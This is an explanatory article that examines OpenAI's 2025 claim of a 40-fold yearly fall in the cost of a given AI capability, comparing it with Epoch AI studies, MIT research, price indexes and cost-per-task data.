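# OpenAI's 2025 claim that the cost of a given AI capability falls about 40-fold a year

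## What OpenAI claimed, and where the number may come from

On 6 November 2025 OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations*, a short essay on how fast AI is improving and what laboratories and governments should do about it. In it, OpenAI wrote that "the cost per unit of a given level of intelligence has fallen steeply" and that "40x per year is a reasonable estimate over the last few years!" At that rate, work that cost $40 at the start of a year would cost $1 at the end of it.

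OpenAI's sentence about cost describes a past decline, over years it doesn't specify, but the paragraphs around it contain forecasts. In the paragraph before, OpenAI says AI has gone from software tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and expects it to soon handle tasks that take days or weeks. In the paragraph after, OpenAI forecasts that AI will make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and, with some hedging, more significant ones from 2028.

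OpenAI gives no source for the number. There is no footnote or chart, and no word on which models it compared or how.

### What there is to measure

A company trains a language model once, on a very large body of data, and then runs it repeatedly to answer people. Running the model is called inference, and customers pay for it by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The list price is the published rate per million tokens before discounts. It is usually lower for the text a customer sends in (input) than for the text the model writes back (output). When OpenAI launched a small model in July 2024, it charged 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) estimates that a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages of an ordinary book.

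Prices alone don't show how capable a model is, so measuring the price of "a given level" of intelligence requires choosing a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, and a score on it. One such level is 86% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The price of that level at each date is the price of the cheapest model that scores at least 86%, and the rate of decline is how fast that price falls. The measurement can start only when a model first reaches the score. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated this condition in a podcast interview with The Times in early 2025. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, he said the price of a level of intelligence falls by about 10-fold a year "once it's achieved".

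"Per unit" is also ambiguous, because the unit could be a token or a finished task. The cost per token is the list price. The cost per task is that price multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses, so a model that reasons at length before it answers can have a low price per token and still be expensive per task.

The word "cost" in OpenAI's claim is also ambiguous. It could mean what OpenAI spends to serve a million tokens or what it charges for them. A developer can lower its prices by becoming more efficient or by accepting a thinner margin. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, interprets the price falls between 2023 and 2025 as a sign of competition as well as efficiency.

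Changes in price and cost can differ widely, as they did in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reported in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that engineering work had cut the cost of serving the company's models by 20%. A day earlier, OpenAI had cut the price of one model, GPT‑5.6 Luna, by 80%. Other savings may explain part of the difference (Friar doesn't break it down), but nobody could have worked out either figure from the other.

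Press coverage of the 40-fold claim blurred this further. The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* reported the claim as a fall in "computing costs" and, one sentence later, in the "price per intelligence unit", which is not OpenAI's wording.

A falling price for an old capability also doesn't mean that the newest model gets cheaper. Five weeks after the post, OpenAI raised its prices to $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens for GPT‑5.2, from $1.25 and $10 for GPT‑5.1. The company's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), reported that a given level of quality had still become cheaper on several tests of multi-step work, because the new model used fewer tokens. The newest models often cost more even as a given capability gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running benchmarks over time, attributes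 much of the recent progress on advanced tests to costlier models.

### What a yearly rate adds up to

If a price falls *r*-fold a year, then after *t* years it has been divided by *r* to the power *t*, and it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln *r* months. The first row below is Moore's law, a rule of thumb about computer chips, in the version Altman uses for comparison (a doubling every 18 months).

| Fall per year | As a percentage | Time to halve | Fall over three years |
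|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Moore's law) | 37% | 18 months | 4-fold |
| 10-fold | 90% | 3.6 months | 1,000-fold |
| 13-fold | 92.3% | 3.2 months | about 2,200-fold |
| 40-fold | 97.5% | 2.3 months | 64,000-fold |

Annual cost declines of 13-fold and 40-fold look similar as percentages (about 92% and 97.5%), but after three years the resulting costs differ by a factor of 29. It therefore matters which rate is right, even though either would be astonishing for almost any other product.

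### OpenAI's other numbers

OpenAI's figures before November 2025 were much lower. In its July 2024 announcement of GPT‑4o mini, OpenAI said the cost per token had fallen 99% since text-davinci-003, a less capable model from 2022. That is a 100-fold fall, or between about 6-fold and 20-fold a year, depending on the starting date in 2022.

The following winter, Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted the passage on 9 February. As evidence, Altman said the price per token fell about 150-fold from GPT‑4 in early 2023 to GPT‑4o in mid-2024. At 10-fold a year, it would have fallen only about 22-fold in those 16 months.

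Altman was still using the round number of 10 in July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington. *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he told the audience OpenAI had made a unit of intelligence cheaper "by more than a factor of 10 each year" over the previous five years. That would be an odd way of saying 40, because over five years a 10-fold annual fall compounds to 100,000-fold and a 40-fold annual fall to about 100-million-fold. The trade site PPC Land reported that Altman also expected the decline to continue for another five years and perhaps speed up, which was a forecast, unlike the sentence OpenAI published in November.

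So the company's public figure roughly quadrupled in under four months, and nothing in the November post explains why.

Later figures have been larger still, and they concern particular tests or problems. The best documented is for ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT‑5.2 Pro had beaten the score that a preview of its o3 model reached a year earlier, at roughly 390 times lower cost. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, backs this figure. It put the o3 preview at 88% for an estimated $4,500 per puzzle and GPT‑5.2 Pro at 90.5% for $11.64, in a statement reproduced in *GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025).

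The measurement is real, but it relies on an estimated price for o3. OpenAI never sold that preview of o3, so ARC Prize used another model's price. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it changed that price twice. In March 2025 it applied the price of o1-pro, and on 10 December, the day before GPT‑5.2 came out, it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

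The choice matters a lot. In November 2025 a comparison circulated in which GPT‑5.1 solved the puzzles for $0.674 each, against $200 for the o3 preview on its cheaper setting. Mordi, writing for an AI news site, reported this as a 300-fold fall in a year. Under the December price the $200 becomes $26, and the same comparison gives 39-fold. Neither model had changed. (The closeness to 40 is presumably a coincidence, since the repricing came a month after OpenAI's post.)

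These comparisons also start from an unusually expensive run, which left plenty of room for later models to be cheaper and so makes the fall in cost look larger. To reach its top score, the o3 preview made 1,024 attempts at every puzzle and used 5.7 billion tokens on a hundred of them.

Altman gave his largest figure at an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) dates the talk to 11 March 2026. In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he says the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem fell about 1,000-fold from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to GPT‑5.4. He first gives the interval as 16 months, then adds that "maybe it was a little bit longer". A 1,000-fold fall works out to close to 180-fold a year over 16 months, or 100-fold a year over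 18 months. He doesn't name the problem or give either cost. Just before giving this figure, he remarked that "People cite whatever amazing statistic they like" about how efficient models have become.

### One way to arrive at 40

The February 2025 essay is probably the best place to look for the origin of the number, because the error in its one worked example is informative. The essay puts the fall in price from GPT‑4 to GPT‑4o at 150-fold. Epoch AI's table of past model prices, which blends input and output rates into a single figure, lists GPT‑4 at $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and GPT‑4o at $7.50 in May 2024, a 5-fold fall.

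GPT‑4o mini, the much smaller model that OpenAI released that July, appears at $0.26. Averaging three parts input at 15 cents with one part output at 60 cents gives 26.25 cents. The drop from $37.50 to $0.26 is 144-fold, so Altman very likely meant the mini model and wrote the wrong name.

To turn that into a yearly rate, take the 16 months between the two releases:

144^(12/16) ≈ 42

Counting the actual 492 days brings it down to almost exactly 40.

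OpenAI has not said that its claim rests on this arithmetic. Besides the match, the evidence for it is that the company's executives repeatedly cite the same two models. Friar did so at Davos in January 2026. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026), she contrasted $33 per million tokens for GPT‑4 with 9 cents for GPT‑4o mini, a 367-fold fall. Those figures are hard to reconcile with 2024 list prices, since OpenAI then charged more than 9 cents for input tokens alone. She may have been counting discounts or the company's own costs. The yearly rate also depends heavily on the end date. It is above 80-fold if measured to the mini model's release and about 8-fold if measured to the date she spoke.

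Even if the reconstruction is correct, the two models did not offer quite the same "level of intelligence" on MMLU. GPT‑4 scored 86% in Epoch's table, and OpenAI reported 82% for GPT‑4o mini. In July 2024, the cheapest model that scored at least 86% was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at a blended price of $2.19. That is a 17-fold fall in 16 months, or about 8-fold a year. On other tests, GPT‑4o mini was comfortably ahead of GPT‑4. It scored 87% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where Epoch's table has GPT‑4 at 67%. Comparing the two models' prices can therefore overstate the fall for one skill and understate it for another.

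The 16-month period is also a problem, because OpenAI wrote "the last few years". If the price of GPT‑4's abilities had kept falling 40-fold a year from March 2023 until the day of the post, a million tokens at that level would have cost about a fifth of a cent. The cheapest model in Epoch AI's table, a small Google model from October 2024, cost 7 cents per million tokens, and its price would have had to fall more than 30-fold in the next 13 months to reach that level.

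A simpler possibility is that OpenAI took the number from Epoch AI. Eight months before OpenAI's post, Epoch AI had reported that the price of matching GPT‑4 on a set of PhD-level science questions was falling 40-fold a year.

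## What Epoch AI measured in 2025 and 2026

The 40-fold figure appeared in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), a short study that Epoch AI published on 12 March 2025. It is one of 21 rates in the study, which range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI used a different method and found an average of 13-fold a year.

### The threshold method

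Epoch AI used six benchmarks in 2025: MMLU, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, MATH level 5 and Chatbot Arena. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, and the two MATH benchmarks are sets of mathematics problems. Chatbot Arena rates models using votes from people who compare two chatbots' replies, rather than an answer key.

Whenever a model beat all earlier models on a benchmark, Epoch AI used its score as a threshold. For each threshold, it went through the models in order of release and recorded each one that scored at least that high and cost less than every earlier model that had done so. This produced a list of record-low prices for each level of performance.

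Epoch AI used list prices per million tokens, averaged with input weighted three times as heavily as output. If a developer sold access to its own model, Epoch AI used the developer's price. Meta didn't sell access to its Llama models, so Epoch AI used the median price across the companies that hosted them. Epoch AI counted a price cut on an existing model as a new entry.

Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

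ln(price) = a − b × (time in years)

On this line, the price falls by a factor of e to the power *b* every year. Epoch AI left out any series with fewer than four prices.

The median of the resulting rates is 50-fold a year. Rates near 9-fold are for performance levels that GPT-3.5 Turbo had reached by mid-2023. The 900-fold rate is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond and is based on four prices over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, or about 62-fold. The 900-fold figure is roughly what that fall would become if it continued at the same pace for a full year.

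### The 40-fold case

GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. These are the record-low prices for that score, with the price on Epoch AI's fitted line beside each one.

| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
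| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The fitted price falls 663-fold in 21 months:

663^(12/21) ≈ 41

Epoch AI rounds this to 40. The actual prices fell less, from $37.50 to $0.12, which is about 312-fold overall, or a little over 26-fold a year. The trend line is steeper because it starts above the first actual price and ends below the last one.

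It also smooths over what happened in between. The price dropped from $6 to 13 cents in less than eleven weeks in the spring of 2024, and then barely moved for seven months. Six prices this uneven can't fix a slope with any precision. The usual 95% confidence interval for this line runs from about 2-fold to about 800-fold a year. (The formula assumes independent errors, which a list of record lows doesn't have, so the interval is only a rough guide.)

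The starting score is uncertain too. Epoch AI had no GPQA Diamond result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so it assumed that the model would have scored the same as the June 2023 version, which performed similarly on many other tests. The 33% threshold is also low, since each question has four options and guessing gets about 25%. Claude 3 Haiku, which brought the price down 12-fold, only just reached the threshold, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA Diamond scores at around 3 percentage points.

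The choice of test matters as much as the fit. Epoch AI's fitted prices give these yearly rates for matching GPT-4 on five of the six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | 16-fold |
| HumanEval | 67% | 36-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | 40-fold |
| MATH level 5 | 23% | about 70-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,186 points | nearly 80-fold |

(The MATH level 5 row uses the June 2023 version of GPT-4.) If OpenAI took its 40-fold figure from this study, it used a mid-range result, which Epoch AI also gives as its example in the opening lines.

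### Weak points in the 2025 data

Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because their price per token is a poor guide to the final bill. Ben Cottier described the problem in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, saying that these models get more accurate as more money is spent on running them, while any fixed level of accuracy quickly gets cheaper. The exclusion was sensible in March 2025, but by November, when OpenAI made its claim, reasoning models were central to what the company sold.

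Other models also differ in how many tokens they use. To see whether this distorted the results, Epoch AI estimated six trends in the cost of running a whole evaluation. Those costs fell about as fast as prices per token. The largest gap was for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on GPQA Diamond, where the evaluation cost fell 200-fold a year and the price per token fell 400-fold. So uneven token use could account for a factor of two in the yearly rate, but not for most of the decline.

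Overfitting is harder to rule out. Developers may train a model on benchmark questions by accident, or design its training with the benchmark in mind, and Epoch AI thinks this has become more common since 2024. A small model can then match an older one on the benchmark but do worse on other tasks.

Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, supplies the last and lowest price in nine of the 21 series. It equalled GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, but its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers, was lower than GPT-4 Turbo's. The lower rating may be a sign of overfitting, but it doesn't prove it, since people also reward tone and layout. Several of the steepest rates of price decline therefore depend on Phi 4 being as good as its test scores suggest.

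The fastest falls Epoch AI found all began after January 2024. When it excluded earlier prices and refitted the trends, the median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, and it concluded that the decline had recently accelerated. The GPT-4 series on GPQA Diamond doesn't follow this pattern, because its four prices from 2024 alone give a fall of about 25-fold a year. Epoch AI was unsure whether the fastest falls would last. In its review of 2025, it summarized the study much more cautiously, as a drop of more than 10-fold between April 2023 and March 2025, without giving a yearly rate.

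### The cost of a correct answer

Epoch AI's larger study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), measures the cost per question rather than the price per token, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, credits the study to Emberson as well as Roodman.

According to *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the method is to draw a curve for each model showing the score it reaches at different levels of spending. Overlaying the models' curves shows the cheapest way to reach a given score at a given date. Reasoning models can be included again, because the cost of an answer includes the cost of all the reasoning behind it.

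Costs fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year, a 13-fold fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary for Epoch AI's newsletter, also reports that costs fell by 39–43% a quarter on games (7- to 10-fold a year) and by 50–52% on mathematics (16- to 19-fold).

Epoch AI's newsletter says the cost has fallen 13-fold a year "over the past five years", but its report, in the sentence that Tabarrok quotes, says "over the past three years". Roodman and Bye explain that the benchmark data cover only the last three years, and that "coarser evidence" suggests a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) likewise reports that the data begin in 2023 and that the earlier figures are estimates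 and extrapolations.

The average also doesn't show long periods when costs barely fell. According to TechSpot, the cost of a given result on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Huxiu treats 47% as a reasonable central value that depends on statistical choices. Roodman and Bye think their numbers are reasonably representative but warn against reading them as exact.

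Their most striking example is a 725-fold fall in just under 18 months. In January 2025, they estimate, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. In mid-2026 GPT‑5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. Over 18 months that works out to about 80-fold a year, six times the study's average. (The starting point is slightly off. The model OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 was o3-mini, and the full o3 followed in April.)

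The end point of $0.0004 buys very little output at Luna's launch price. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gives that price, from July, as $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At those rates, $0.0004 buys at most 67 output tokens, or about 50 words, even ignoring the cost of input. After the 80% price cut that Willison (2026) reported on 30 July, it buys up to 333 tokens, so the estimate more likely uses the lower price. If so, the price cut accounts for a factor of five, and without it the fall would be about 145-fold, or 28-fold a year.

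### Faster than DNA sequencing

According to Roodman and Bye, AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity.

"Four times faster" here refers to logarithmic rates, not to the size of the yearly fall, as the battery figures make clear. TechSpot reports that batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, a logarithmic rate of ln 100 / 33, or about 0.14 a year. The rate for AI is ln 13, or about 2.56 a year, which is 18 times as high. The same calculation in reverse gives the yearly fall for each technology.

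| Technology | AI's rate as a multiple | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 47% |
| Computing | 6 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 13% |
| Electricity | 54 | 5% |

AI's cost fell about as much in a quarter as the cost of DNA sequencing did in a year. The comparison favors AI in one respect, because it sets three measured years against averages over decades, which include each technology's slow periods. The data for computing and electricity also end early, in 2001 and 1973 respectively, according to TechSpot. Still, the gap is so wide that comparing better-matched periods would probably narrow it but not close it for batteries or electricity.

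### Costs fall fastest when a capability is new

Roodman and Bye also found that how fast the cost falls depends on how long ago AI first reached a given score. At first the cost falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for something no other model can do, until competitors catch up and better technology brings the price down.

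The 75-fold rate describes the start of the decline, and no capability keeps it up for a year. As an illustration, suppose the logarithmic rate slows evenly over the two years, from ln 75 (4.32) to ln 4.7 (1.55). After one year it is 2.93. The total fall over a period is then *e* raised to the average rate times the number of years:

- first year: e^((4.32 + 2.93) / 2) ≈ 37-fold
- both years: e^(4.32 + 1.55) ≈ 350-fold

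A task that cost $1 when a model first managed it would cost about 2.7 cents a year later and 0.3 cents after two years. The cost would fall only about 9-fold in the second year. These figures assume that the decline slows at a steady rate. If it slowed sharply in the first few months, the total decline would be smaller.

### Why the two studies differ

The age of a capability probably explains much of the gap between the first study's median of 50-fold a year and the second's average of 13-fold. In the 2025 data, the six series that span less than a year all show rates above 170-fold, while the nine that span at least 18 months show rates between 9-fold and about 80-fold. Short series cover only the period just after a model first reaches the score, when the price is falling fastest.

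In 2025, Epoch AI attributed the same pattern to a recent acceleration. This explanation is hard to separate from the effect of a capability level's age, meaning the time since a model first reached it, because the short series cover almost only 2024. Age can't fully explain the pattern, because Epoch AI also found faster falls in 2024 at levels that models had reached earlier. But age would explain why rates of 200-fold or more a year don't show up in a three-year average.

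The studies also measure different things. One follows the price per token of models that don't reason at length, up to February 2025. The other follows the cost per question up to the middle of 2026, includes reasoning models, and uses some different tests. The drop from 50 to 13 therefore isn't evidence that the decline slowed after early 2025. In price-index research, Zhu (2026) argues more broadly in *The Price of Intelligence* that the measured rate of decline depends almost entirely on the method.

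The results are consistent. A rate of 13-fold lies inside the 2025 range, close to the 16-fold for matching GPT-4 on MMLU. A rate of 40-fold a year also fits some cases, including, if the illustration above is roughly right, the first year after a model reaches a new level. But OpenAI wrote of "the last few years", and the 2026 average fits a period that long better.

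## What other studies and price indexes find

Estimates from outside Epoch AI put the annual fall in AI prices anywhere from 7% to more than 60-fold. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies count as a price and which models they include.

### The cost of running a benchmark

Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT found in *The Price of Progress* (November 2025, revised March 2026) that the cost of a given AI capability fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They calculated the cost of running each model on a full benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any host charged at the time. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025. Besides GPQA Diamond, they used AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

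They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted this equation to the rest:

ln(cost of a run) = a + b × score + c × (time in years)

The coefficient *c* shows how the cost of an unchanged score moves over time. (The score is on a logit scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%.)

| Benchmark | Fall per year | 90% interval | Open models only | Open models, without hardware gains |
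|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models | too few models |

A rate of 40-fold a year lies outside all three intervals, while 13-fold lies inside two and just above the third. The SWE-bench interval is so wide that it includes a rise in cost.

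The last two columns are an attempt to isolate technical progress. Anyone with suitable chips can run an open model, so the companies that host one compete and can't charge much more than it costs them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the price of open models as a better guide to running costs. Chips of a given performance also get about 30% cheaper a year. Removing that effect leaves a fall of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and model design. That figure is for the best open models; when they included every open model, the fall on GPQA Diamond was only 1.2-fold a year, before any adjustment for hardware.

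The rate also depends heavily on the benchmark score. Costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, not far from OpenAI's figure of about 40-fold, but 1.7-fold a year in the lowest band.

*The Price of Progress* gives three reasons for finding slower price declines than Epoch AI's 9- to 900-fold a year. It counts the extra tokens that reasoning models use, it includes far more models per benchmark, and its data start in April 2024, so it may miss an unusually rapid early phase. The third reason fits poorly with Epoch AI's data, in which prices fell faster after January 2024 than before. The token count is more convincing, since Epoch AI left reasoning models out in 2025.

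Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model scored best rose 3- to 18-fold a year. These models were larger and reasoned for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond over time was associated with higher spending per run.

### A faster fall on coding tasks

Costs fell much faster on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code, gets the result and tries again. The cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, which is roughly a 64-fold drop a year.

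This rate comes from tracking the cheapest model at each 5-point step in accuracy, up to 55%. Each cost is expressed as a fraction of what that accuracy cost when a model first achieved it, and a single line is fitted to all the steps together. The rate is about 34-fold a year if all the error is assumed to be in the costs, and nearly 150-fold if it is all assumed to be in the dates. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with only about a year of usable data, the same two assumptions give 31-fold and more than 3,000-fold.

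The cost of matching GPT-4's score on WeirdML fell more slowly, from about 60 cents per task with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3 70B in the summer of 2025. That is a 430-fold drop in just over two years, or about 16-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper partly because it also includes higher scores, which models had reached more recently, and Epoch AI's later work suggests that costs fall fastest soon after models first reach a score.

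### How price indexes work

Statistical agencies that track inflation usually aim to measure how prices changed across a whole market. They have two standard ways to do this when products keep changing.

A matched-model index tracks each product's price over time. Suppose a developer sells a model for $10 per million tokens and later adds a much better one at the same price. The index records no fall because neither model's price has changed, even though $10 now buys a better model.

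A hedonic index uses regression to estimate the price of a fixed amount of quality:

ln(price) = a + b × capability + (an effect for each month)

The coefficient *b* is the extra price associated with extra capability. The monthly effects show how prices changed for models of the same capability. In the example above, the arrival of the better model would lower the index.

Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, built matched-model and hedonic price indexes from 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, and estimated capability from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year. The main hedonic index fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. In logarithms, the hedonic decline is 0.51 a year (0.11 to 0.89).

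This 40% fall is much smaller than OpenAI's claimed 40-fold fall. Something that cost $100 would cost $60 after a 40% fall, which is a 1.7-fold fall, and $2.50 after a 40-fold fall.

The whole decline in the hedonic index came from better models, as the average list price of the models on sale rose slightly. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. In the first seven months of 2026 the index rose about 5% overall, with an interval that runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

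Zhu's first version reported a faster decline, with a log rate of 0.73, because it included August 2026. That month's prices came from a different kind of source than the rest, and most were for models whose listings were missing from the earlier data. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu's revision therefore uses data only through July.

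### When benchmark questions leak

A hedonic index can be no more accurate than its measure of capability. Contamination, the leaking of benchmark questions into training data, can inflate that measure for newer models.

Zhu uses ten benchmarks to place older and newer models on a common capability scale. Zhu tested whether nine of them worked differently depending on a model's release year, and found signs that six did. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so could other differences between older and newer models.

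Removing the six suspect benchmarks barely changed the models' ranking (rank correlation 0.998), but it did change the index. The table shows the yearly fall under three ways of handling uncertainty about each model's capability.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 20 plausible values for each model (main method) | 40% | 29% |
| Pull uncertain estimates toward the average for models that appeared in the same month | 53% | 30% |
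| Ignore the uncertainty | 59% | 32% |

The index can change while the ranking stays the same because the regression uses the distances between models. Without the six benchmarks, measured capability rose about as much as before, but the regression estimated a smaller price difference for each step in capability, so the same improvement had a smaller effect on the index. In the right-hand column, only the last interval excludes a flat or rising price.

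Even the largest of these estimates, 59% a year, is only a 2.4-fold decline, so contamination can't explain why the index falls so much more slowly than Epoch AI's measure.

### Why the indexes fall so much more slowly

The hedonic index covers the whole market, including expensive models that nobody looking for the lowest price would choose. Roodman's 13-fold result for Epoch AI tracks only the cheapest way to reach a given score and, as TechSpot points out, doesn't measure an average price.

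The index also counts every listing equally, whether or not anyone uses it. Zhu tested the effect of this on 56 models with 2025 usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. In a simpler version of the hedonic regression, prices fell 7-fold over a year when each model counted equally, and about 22-fold when heavily used models counted for more. This is a small sample from one marketplace, but it suggests that buyers may have seen much larger price falls than the main index shows.

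Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among capable models, which is closer to the threshold method. For models above the median capability of January 2025, that price fell 37% a year, or 1.6-fold (a log rate of 0.46). For models above the 75th percentile, it fell 57% a year, or 2.3-fold (a log rate of 0.84). Both declines are still far smaller than 40-fold, so the difference in coverage can't be the whole explanation.

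The age of the capability probably matters here, because several models already offered both levels in January 2025 and the steep early part of the decline may have been over. Roodman found that two years after a model first reached a score, the cost of achieving it was still falling 4.7-fold a year. The 75th-percentile rate comes close to that only at the top of its uncertainty range, about 4.3-fold.

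The two studies also cover different months. Epoch AI's data begin in 2023 and include the steep price drops of 2024. Zhu's data start after those drops and end just before another round of cuts, which began with GPT‑5.6 Luna at the end of July 2026. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT‑5.6 Sol.

An older OECD price index covers some of the earlier period. According to Zhu, it fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025 after adjusting for quality, which is 5-fold over 22 months, or 2.4-fold a year. The index covers more than text models, so it is hard to compare with either study, but it suggests that the period alone doesn't explain the gap.

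The remaining difference is that Zhu's index uses prices per token, while Epoch AI's 2026 study uses the cost per question. Zhu also tried to build an index of the cost per completed task but could not establish a decline. Two of the three versions rose and one fell, but none of the results was distinguishable from no change.

Zhu concludes that those results can't test Epoch AI's 13-fold figure. Zhu had only one token count for each model, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest ways to reach a given score.

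### Recent comparisons per task

Artificial Analysis reports the average cost of a task alongside each model's score on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

The index shows that list prices can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026 at 2.5 times the list price of GPT‑5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task.

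Cheaper models soon caught up with Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that a task cost $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.72 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point lower. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra in November at about 15% of its cost per task, which works out to roughly $0.49.

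The cost fell almost 7-fold in ten weeks. Most of the drop came from Sol's list price, which is a fifth as high ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, against $10 and $50). The rest came from using fewer tokens or from cheaper cached input (text the model has already processed).

Converting the ten-week fall to a yearly rate would give a fall of more than 20,000-fold, which is meaningless. OpenAI set both prices, and the comparison starts with a new flagship at its launch price. The equal overall scores also leave out differences between tasks. On the firm's separate index of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, which had scored 2 points lower than Astra.

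CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) uses the same cost-per-task data to make a more useful comparison, over a full year. It estimated in August that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. The estimate comes from a neuroscience software company's blog post rather than a full study. Still, it covers reasoning models and a broad mix of tasks, and 30-fold is closer to OpenAI's figure than most full-year results are.

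### Could subsidies explain the fall?

All of these studies use prices. A common objection is that AI companies lose money and investors cover the difference, so prices may be falling only because the companies are selling at a growing loss.

If that were the main cause, the share of revenue left after paying to run the models should have shrunk, but for OpenAI's paying customers it grew. The Information's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* (2025) reports that this share, which OpenAI calls its compute margin, rose from roughly 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and 70% in October 2025. The figures come from a person with knowledge of the company's finances.

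In other words, OpenAI spent about 65 cents on running models for every dollar of revenue from these customers at the start, and about 30 cents at the end. Its costs fell 2.2-fold relative to its revenue, while its list prices for a given level of performance were also falling. Cheaper technology doesn't explain the whole drop. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* also mentions lower rents for computing power and a more expensive subscription tier, which raises the margin without making anything cheaper to run.

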